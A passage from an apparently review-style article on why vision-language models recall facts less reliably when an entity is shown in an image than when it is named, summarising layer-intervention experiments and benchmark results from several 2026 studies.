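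Disabling early feed-forward networks at the image positions made both models rely more on the false statement. For named entities, attention to the statement normally reduced the influence of these networks, but for pictures it hardly did. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the models identify visual entities too late to detect the conflict.

Yet the early networks could hardly retrieve a fact about the Eiffel Tower unless something in the image vectors identified it. More precisely, the vectors may identify the tower well enough for recall but not yet match its name in the text. In support of this, copying image vectors from late layers into the first layer made the models give stored answers almost as often as they did for named entities. However, damaged image vectors could have a similar effect, because the model would have only the false statement to rely on. With chain-of-thought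 prompting, gaps of 16 to 31 points remained in the three models tested.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) measured how common the recall problem is by testing four VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on PopVQA. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases, the model recognised the entity but answered the question correctly only when the text named it. In about 37%, the model recognised the entity but answered incorrectly either way, so missing facts were the more common problem.

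These results are compatible with the equal scores for Gemma-3-12B in the benchmark. Vo and colleagues count the questions that a model answers only when given the name, but don't subtract those it answers only when given the image. Their recognition test is also easier, because the model confirms the correct name and rejects three wrong ones instead of producing the name itself.

Recent results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest a small gap on difficult questions. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that the model answered 6% and 11% of questions correctly from photographs in two benchmarks, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. It could name only 35% and 47% of the entities, so recognition failures could explain the whole difference. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports larger drops, of about 8 to 28 points, when an image replaces the name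 of a cultural concept, with the largest for GPT-5.2. Recognition failures could also contribute to these drops.

In VLMs that write long chains of reasoning before answering, recognition itself appears to be the main difficulty. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on 1,257 questions. On average, 76.3% of errors came from identifying the wrong entity, and naming the entity corrected 84.9% of those. The benchmark in *Too Late to Recall* would have discarded cases where the model misidentified the entity.

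Min and colleagues also tested what helps these models recognise an entity. They took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and inserted a sentence into its reasoning before the point where it had proposed a wrong name. A distinctive visual clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The models therefore already stored information about the entities but often failed to pick out the identifying detail. Once such a model has written the correct name, late recognition in a single pass should matter less than it does for a model that answers immediately.
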